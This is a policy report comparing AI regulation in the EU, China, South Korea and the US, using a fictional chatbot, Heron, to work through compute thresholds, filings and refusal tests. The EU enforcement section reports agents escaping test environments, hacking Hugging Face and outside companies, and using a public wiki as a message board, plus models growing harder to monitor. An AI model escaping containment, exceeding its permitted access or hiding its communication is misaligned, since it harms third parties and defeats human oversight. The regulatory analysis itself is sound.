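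CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes this standard as part of a broader set and suitable for any sector. It should help the CV-screening company organise its work. But a quality management standard can require a procedure for choosing a fairness threshold without specifying whether the threshold should be 80% or 90%. The company will have to look to later standards for help with that choice, and they may not appear until after it has finished designing the tool.

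### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules were due to apply. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June, though some accounts date the adoption to 29 May. The regulation is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July.

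The rules for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products under the safety laws in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay. The standards and official guidance were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing conformity. Companies would have had to prove compliance without knowing what proof would be enough, and in some countries without anyone to ask. The rules will apply from the new dates even if the standards are late again.

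A system already on the market when the rules take effect doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. If the CV-screening company sold its first copy on 1 December 2027, it could keep selling that version indefinitely without an assessment, so it has a strong incentive to launch before the rules take effect. Most AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but that depends on how authorities interpret "significant". Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

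The Omnibus is also meant to reduce duplication. Where a product safety law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, the Commission can limit the matching requirements of the Act. It must publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules by 1 August 2027 and specify where the limits apply by 2 August 2027. A system that meets the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Manufacturers of products such as medical devices can now use the procedure for trials in real conditions, previously open only to providers of Annex III systems.

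### How much a self-assessment proves

A signed declaration is weak evidence that the CV-screening tool is safe. The company listed the risks, chose the metric, set the threshold, picked the recruiters who labelled the test data, decided how much remaining risk was acceptable and then judged whether the tool passed. Even an honest company can resolve each doubt in its own favour. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in the 737 MAX within seconds, even though a regulator was reviewing part of its work.

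The reply is that the declaration is backed by written records and later checks. The company has to put its claims in writing before anyone complains, so it can't easily invent a bias test afterwards. The people who sign the reports may have to explain them. An authority can compare the file with the logs and run its own tests, then fine the company or take the tool off the market. This is rather like income tax, where people declare what they earn and the threat of an audit keeps most of them fairly honest.

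That threat has to be credible. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an authority examines the CV-screening tool and finds a serious breach. With a maximum fine of €120,000, the expected fine is at most €2,400, probably less than a careful bias study would cost. Having to withdraw its main product from sale would hurt the company far more, so withdrawal may be the better deterrent. But authorities would still need enough staff to examine the files and enough expertise to understand them, and slow progress in setting up these authorities was one reason for the delay.

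Rejected applicants can't do much of this checking. An applicant sees only her own rejection, but discrimination by a ranking tool shows up in the results for thousands of people. She could sue the employer under discrimination law, but she has no general right to see the provider's technical file. The EU's new directive on defective products won't help her much, because it covers losses such as injury and damaged property, not a missed job.

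The Commission could require outside assessment without new legislation. Article 43 allows it to extend the notified body procedure to the other seven areas of Annex III, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It will know little about how well internal control works until authorities have inspected many providers' files, and providers don't need to have these files ready until December 2027.

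## How the EU AI Act treats general-purpose models

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models already apply, unlike its rules for high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2025, companies have had to document any new general-purpose model they release in the EU, and makers of the most capable models have also had to look for and reduce large-scale dangers. For models released before that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

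The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by intended purpose, which these models lack. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. Under the proposal, a start-up that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model would have had to prove on its own that the tool was safe, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. No one would have had to examine how the model itself could be misused.

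The Council and Parliament each drafted rules to fill the gap. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for letting model developers regulate themselves, partly to protect European start-ups. The compromise reached that December put light duties on developers of all general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of the most capable models. The European Parliament describes the Act as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

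### Duties for every model

In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines that set a rough threshold for general-purpose models of 10²³ FLOP of training compute, provided the model can generate text, speech, images or video. The model behind the chatbot Heron took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, sixty times the threshold, so its maker has to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Article 53 requires the maker to write a technical file on how it trained and tested the model, including the computing power it used. The maker must give this file to the AI Office, which supervises model providers, on request. It must also give separate documents to companies that build on the model. The start-up with the travel assistant would learn from these what the model can do and where it tends to fail.

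The maker also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, under which publishers and artists can refuse to let companies mine their work for data. It must publish a summary of its training data using the AI Office's template, including which websites supplied most of the scraped text. Many developers have published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

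Open-source developers have fewer duties. If Heron's maker let anyone download, use, change and share the model, and published its weights (the trained parameters) and architecture, it wouldn't need to write the technical file or the documents for other companies. It would still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which makes sense because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

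None of these duties requires developers to show that their models are safe. A company could meet all of them with a dangerous model, as long as it described the model accurately.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

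Suppose Heron's maker plans a successor with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold. Training would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through, but the company can't wait until then to tell the Commission. Article 52 requires notice within two weeks of when the company knows the model will reach the threshold, and the company can calculate this before training begins. If managers approve the plan on 10 January, the notice is due by 24 January. The AI Office therefore learns about the model months before the public does.

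The company can contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The burden of proof is on the company, and if the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, the model keeps its classification. The company's best argument would probably be that the model performs well below the leading models on capability tests. This argument has become easier to make for a model just over the compute threshold, because the leading models have improved so much since 2023.

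The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold after considering factors such as test results, the number of users and the tools a model can reach. After six months, the company can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons. A panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office an alert. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, most of the experts work in academia, and they also advise on how to classify and evaluate models.

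### What the threshold misses

The six-times rule covers only initial training on a fixed body of text. Developers now also spend a great deal of compute on later training, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its successes. The Act counts this compute because, under Recital 111, the total includes any computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

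This could push Heron's present model over the threshold. The model has 100 billion parameters and has used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP so far. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so each practice token uses roughly 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the company has the model write six trillion tokens of practice answers and trains it on all of them, it adds 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is then 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company must notify the Commission, which it would not have predicted from the simple rule.

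The Act doesn't count compute that a model uses after release. Many models can solve harder problems when they reason for longer, so a customer who pays for an hour of reasoning may see abilities that a tester with a one-minute limit never saw. Connecting the model to a web browser or a laboratory robot doesn't add to the total either.

A capable model can also fall below the threshold if its design is efficient. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and only the parameters in use count toward training compute. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion for each token would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than half the threshold. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and developers have improved them a great deal since legislators chose the threshold.

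The threshold has also become too low because ordinary commercial models now exceed it, whereas very few models did in 2023. Each model above the threshold adds to the AI Office's work. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to update the figure as the technology changes, but it does not appear to have changed it by early December 2026. A higher figure would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer companies but would miss more of the efficient models, so the Commission would have to designate more models individually.

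### The Code of Practice on safety and security

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four extra duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on its safeguards. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

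Article 56 left those details to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote it with input from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover the duties of all model providers, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter must first write a safety framework. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. The company must also look for other risks. These requirements could improve on what developers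 did before the Code. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that most companies described open research questions instead of safeguards.

For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers and decides in advance which are acceptable. Heron's maker might define one tier as "can guide a novice through most steps of making a known nerve agent" and commit to releasing a model that reaches it only with safeguards of a stated strength. The company has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds every systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it.

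The company still sets the tiers, but the Code requires it to justify them, which is more than Article 9 requires of a CV-screening company deciding which risks are acceptable. The Code also requires the company to assign responsibility for managing systemic risk and for checking that work. Few companies had written down these responsibilities in 2025. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% for internal audit.

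### The model report and outside evaluators

Before release, the company writes a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong, and how it reached its decision. The report includes the test results, a description of the safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators. A good one would amount to a safety case, though the Code doesn't require that format.

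The company must give the AI Office the report by the day of release. It may take up to 15 more business days if it has sent a shorter interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. So if Heron's successor came out on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report might not arrive until 22 March, after millions of people had used the model. Even a report delivered on the day of release gives the AI Office no time to study it before the model is available. The AI Office can use the report to decide what to ask about afterwards, and the company must keep the report up to date.

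The Code also requires companies to have independent outside evaluators assess the model. A company can skip this for a given risk if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Companies could end up using this second exception often, because few organisations, including METR, can do such work on frontier models.

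The AI Office has begun work on the skills and independence that evaluators need, with a workshop described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission also sought advice on "embedded" evaluations in its *Call for participants*. But under the Code, the company chooses its evaluator, so an evaluator who wants more work has some reason to be lenient.

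Signatories also agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and serious harm to someone's health within fifteen. The first report can be brief, with more detail to follow.

### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign in July, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to other parts, especially those on copyright. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have now signed and are implementing the Code.

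A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice still has to obey Articles 53 and 55. It must show by other adequate means that it complies, and the Commission has warned that it may send such companies more questions. Signatories can use the Code to show compliance. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

But following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards do that, as the European Parliament points out, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards organisations to write any for general-purpose models. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to a standard. In a dispute, however, the AI Office could still argue that Article 55 required more, even if Heron's maker had followed the Code fully, and a court would not start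 by presuming that the company had complied.

This leaves signatories with less certainty than makers of high-risk systems may eventually have. One reason is that a presumption based on the Code would largely protect companies for following their own frameworks. The standards organisations, already late with their work on high-risk systems, might also find it even harder to write a standard for models that developers replace every few months.

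### What the AI Office can do without an approval power

A company does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model. It notifies the Commission, decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, submits its report, and can then release the model without waiting for the AI Office to respond. Legally, this is a duty to notify combined with self-assessment.

Since 2 August 2026, however, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules.

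| Provision | Power | Known formal use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests since 24 August 2026, later including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| Article 93 | Require a company to comply or reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Article 101 | Fine a company | None |

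Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the AI Office prefers to settle doubts through "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve. Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Office will usually hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Commission can then make these commitments binding.

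If talks fail, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint experts. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. A regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists what the regulation covers, including how the Commission selects experts and protects confidential information, and how a company can reply to preliminary findings. The draft regulation would have let the Commission demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it, according to the law firm CMS. That is far more than METR could insist on at Anthropic.

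The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Article 101 of the Act allows fines only when a company acts intentionally or negligently, but it can be fined for breaking the main rules or for failing to answer a request for information properly. Without the second ground, a company could avoid a finding against its model by refusing to answer.

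If a developer earns most of its money outside the EU, losing the EU market could cost it more or less than the fine, depending on its customers. A recall would have little effect on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### The first requests

The AI Office already faced difficult cases when its powers began. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Days after OpenAI revealed this, Anthropic said some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. EU officials said both developers had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

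The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Mätzler adds that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

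Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and after that the company risks a fine.

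Cornelißen reports that these requests mostly went to companies that were not already in informal talks with the AI Office. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, whose agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission's spokesman would not disclose when the report arrived. Whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay could depend on that date, because its leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. On 11 September the same spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recall as a last resort.

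By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing doesn't seem to have been an Article 92 evaluation. Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model before the AI Office could demand it, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission confirmed this in November. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second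 regular meeting*. The expert panel helped write the questions. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Whether the Act reaches a failed test

Both sets of hacks happened during testing, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the rules cover models that escape from a laboratory. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

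It is also reasonable to argue that the Act applies despite the exemption. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has left the test in any ordinary sense. The AI Office has a weaker case if the company never sells the model, since the duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market. The Office could still argue that poor containment of one model shows that the company manages the risks of its other models badly too. No court has ruled on these questions, and companies could raise the exemption if the Commission tried to fine them.

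### Checking what companies report

Agence Europe reports that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, just over 40 of whom work on AI safety. The office supervises companies that spend tens of billions of euros a year on AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

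Tips from insiders and customers could make up for some of this. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. An employee who knows that a company left a failed test out of its report could help more than an additional inspector.

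Pour Demain, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell want the EU to go further. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, they object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the AI Office to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify figures such as training compute, which determine who has to comply. A company that reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that had taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ would appear to be exempt from the duties in Article 55, and the AI Office would need the company's computing records to discover the true figure.

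## Checks before public launch in China and South Korea

In China, unlike in the EU, the provider of a public chatbot generally has to wait for government clearance before launch. The provider tests the chatbot against a national standard and sends the results to the internet regulator, which issues a filing number if satisfied. South Korea has a broad AI law, but it mostly leaves companies to do their own checks.

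### What a Chinese provider files

Seven government bodies issued China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that only does research or keeps its model for its own staff.

Article 17 also requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. That description fits almost any popular chatbot. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces algorithm filing to a March 2022 rule on recommendation systems, such as those that choose short videos. For generative AI, the regulator has added a separate filing for the service itself.

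The provider applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national office completes the filing. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers only with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

The main document is a report on the security assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, describes its contents. For each requirement, the provider or an assessor it hires records whether the service conforms, doesn't conform or is exempt, and attaches evidence. If the provider does the assessment itself, three managers must sign the report: its legal representative, the person responsible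 for the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part. The provider may report meeting only some of the requirements if it explains why, so the regulator has some discretion.

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC was also testing models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance with batches of questions and reviewing their training data.

### Whether the filing works as permission

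The Chinese procedure is formally a filing but works much like a licence in practice. A law firm writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, calls the security assessment a pivotal step in bringing a product to market. TC260 told providers in 2024 that they could build on another company's foundation model only if it had been through the filing. Live services must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so customers and competitors can see when a number is missing.

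Apple now also asks developers for compliance information when they submit a new generative AI app for mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Developers of existing apps have until 31 January 2027 to supply it.

Apple went through the process for its AI features, Apple Intelligence, which it launched in the United States in October 2024. The CAC listed the iPhone version in July 2026, and *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) treated the listing as approval. In November, *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apple planned its first consumer release in China for December. The filing can't explain the whole two-year delay, because Apple also needed Chinese partners, reportedly Baidu and Alibaba, and planned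 to launch about five months after the listing.

Some products reach the public without complying. By July 2026, an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. Some of these may have broken content rules rather than skipped the filing. The Interim Measures let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a breach. Launching without a filing number would be a serious risk for a large company with a well-known product.

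The Chinese system therefore comes close to approval regulation in Carpenter's sense. The Interim Measures also set no deadline for the regulator to answer, so a developer that gets no answer is in effect refused.

### The tests and the pass marks

The tests now come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the main figures from TC260-003, which TC260 issued in 2024. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports the filing process, so a provider that ignored it would struggle to get a filing number.

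Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting from a website or other source, the provider checks a random sample, and it must leave the source alone if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection. Then it samples the training data as a whole and tests the model's answers:

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
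| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
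| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The provider draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which it writes itself and updates at least once a month. The bank must cover all 31 risks in the standard, with at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The software checks answers with classifiers and a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which the provider updates weekly.

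For the refusal tests, the provider needs two further banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, covering the same 17 risks. The second contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The second bank stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

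Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot called Heron in China and tests it with the smallest samples allowed. Heron gives 930 acceptable answers out of 1,000, or 93%, and refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 97%. Both results pass. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7%, because its engineers trained it to avoid Chinese history. Heron therefore fails, and the engineers have to teach it which questions about history it may answer and how.

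A sample of 1,000 is large enough for a pass mark of 90%. A model that gave acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing. The sample is far too small to detect rare failures, but the standard isn't designed to detect them, since a model can pass with up to 100 bad answers. This is stricter than it sounds, because the questions are meant to cover the listed risks and the test uses the model's raw output, before any filter removes bad answers. Still, a provider that writes its own questions can make them easy, which may be one reason officials ask their own.

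### What counts as safe

The Chinese word in the standard's title, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Zou, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, describes the Interim Measures as particularly concerned with the content that public services produce. The list of 31 risks fits that description. It has five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information
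- nine kinds of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, gender, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health
- two failings, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, in services that need to be especially reliable, such as medical information.

Regulators anywhere would worry about many of these, but the first group also makes the test a tool of political censorship. A model could lose marks for harming the national image if it accurately described a government failure, and gain marks for repeating the official account. A filing number is therefore evidence that the Chinese state finds a chatbot acceptable, which overlaps only partly with the chatbot being safe for users.

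Neither document requires tests for catastrophic risks. TC260's 2024 version told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to its use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test or threshold to this advice, which the 2025 standard leaves out. A question about making a nerve agent might appear in the question bank under terrorism, and the model would be expected to refuse it. But nobody has to find out whether the model could help a determined person build a weapon, or how long its refusals would hold against a skilled attacker, so Heron could pass every test in the table and still have unmeasured dangerous abilities.

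### Filings, waiting times and the changes of 2026

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 446 new filings in 2025 and a total of 748 at the end of that year. The pace has since increased, with another 497 filings completed in the first ten months of 2026. These figures cover only successful filings, so nobody outside the CAC can calculate how often it rejects applications without knowing how many failed or were withdrawn.

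Figures for waiting times are scarce. In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time there to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had 216 filed models by then, more than any other city or province, and companies elsewhere may wait longer. Although two months is shorter than a drug review, it is a long time for a company that replaces its model every few months. The standard eases this because providers must repeat their own safety assessment after an important update but don't have to wait for the regulator again.

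In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments also announced rules for AI that imitates a human companion, summarised in GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). Providers must define safety requirements for every stage from deployment to closing the service down, and may not give users' conversations to third parties. The rules took effect in July, and one such service was among the 133 that completed the filing in September and October. The CAC has also begun to list AI that runs on the phone itself. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports seven of these services in July and August, and three more followed by the end of October. The 2025 standard requires them to have a safety module on the device that checks output and keeps logs. China still has no general AI law, though its planning agency said in July that it would speed up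 work on one.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The Act has two sets of safety duties, one triggered by how people use a system and the other by the computing power used to train it.

The first set applies to "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems. It covers systems used in listed areas that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loans, school assessment and the police's use of biometric data. Under Article 33, a company must check in advance whether its product is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. If the product is high-impact, Article 34 requires the company to plan how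 it will manage risks, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep records of these steps.

In South Korea, the company checks its own compliance. It should try to obtain outside certification before launch (Article 30) and assess the effect on people's basic rights (Article 35), but neither is compulsory. A Korean company selling a CV-screening tool would therefore do much of the same work as its EU counterpart, but would not need the EU's declaration of conformity or CE marking.

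The second set, in Article 32, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to report the results to the ministry. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's figure. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk. Heron's planned successor, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have to meet the EU's duties for systemic risk but would reach only about a third of the Korean threshold. Article 32 does not require companies to get the ministry's permission before releasing a model.

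South Korea's maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). If a company neglects its risk management, the ministry must first order it to stop or correct the breach, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which runs until late January 2027. For a large developer, an order to suspend a product would matter far more than the fine.

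### Whether a check before launch stops developers from competing

China has required a check before public launch since 2023, and its AI industry has grown very quickly, although opponents of such checks often argue that a country that adopts them will lose its industry to countries that don't. Cao (2026), in *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*, reports that 602 million people in China used generative AI in December 2025, 141.7% more than a year before. The leading models from Beijing alone had 1.439 billion registered users, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026). That is more than China's population, so many people must have several accounts. Chinese developers also compete abroad, where many companies build on their downloadable models.

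This is enough to refute the strongest version of the claim, that any compulsory check before launch makes an industry uncompetitive. But Chinese developers might have grown faster without the check, and there is no similar country without one to compare with China. Chinese developers also have a huge home market where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots, so a two-month delay there rarely loses them customers to American rivals, while European and Korean developers have no such protection.

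The check also applies only when a company offers a service to the Chinese public, so developers can train models, test them and use them internally without waiting. Thousands of small firms can build on a model that has already been filed and need only register. The American translators of the national standard consider it unclear how far its stricter requirements can be enforced in a competitive industry where developers update their models rapidly. If enforcement is patchy, the success of Chinese companies is weaker evidence about how much a strictly enforced check would burden developers.

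The larger difficulty is that the proposed checks on frontier models would measure dangerous capabilities rather than the content of answers. A Chinese provider that fails can usually retrain its model to answer or refuse particular questions and rerun the few thousand test questions within days. A developer whose model gave real help with biological weapons might need months of work on safeguards, with specialists attacking each new version, and might still be unable to show that the safeguards worked. It might have to withhold the model altogether. China's experience suggests that developers can tolerate a routine content test that most serious applicants eventually pass, but it includes no case of a regulator holding back a country's best model because it was too capable.

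South Korea can't fill that gap yet. Its AI Basic Act has been in force for less than a year, the ministry isn't imposing fines, and the law doesn't require outside approval before launch. If Korean developers gain or lose ground in the next few years, the law will be only one of many possible reasons.

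## United States law: state disclosure rules and voluntary federal review

No U.S. law requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. Three states require the largest developers to publish how they manage risk, and the federal government invites developers to submit new models for early testing. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to force two of Anthropic's models off the market three days after their release, so American developers now have to plan for a possible government veto even though no AI statute provides for one.

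### What three states require

California acted first, with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank on data policy, finds that all three laws impose much the same duties.

The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as South Korea's, so the planned successor to the chatbot Heron would fall short. Suppose Heron's maker then trains a third model, with 800 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens:

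6 × (8 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

All three laws would cover that model. The heavier duties fall only on "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Heron's maker had $300 million in annual revenue, SB 53 would still require a report on the model but not a safety framework.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the starting dates of the two newer laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

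| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
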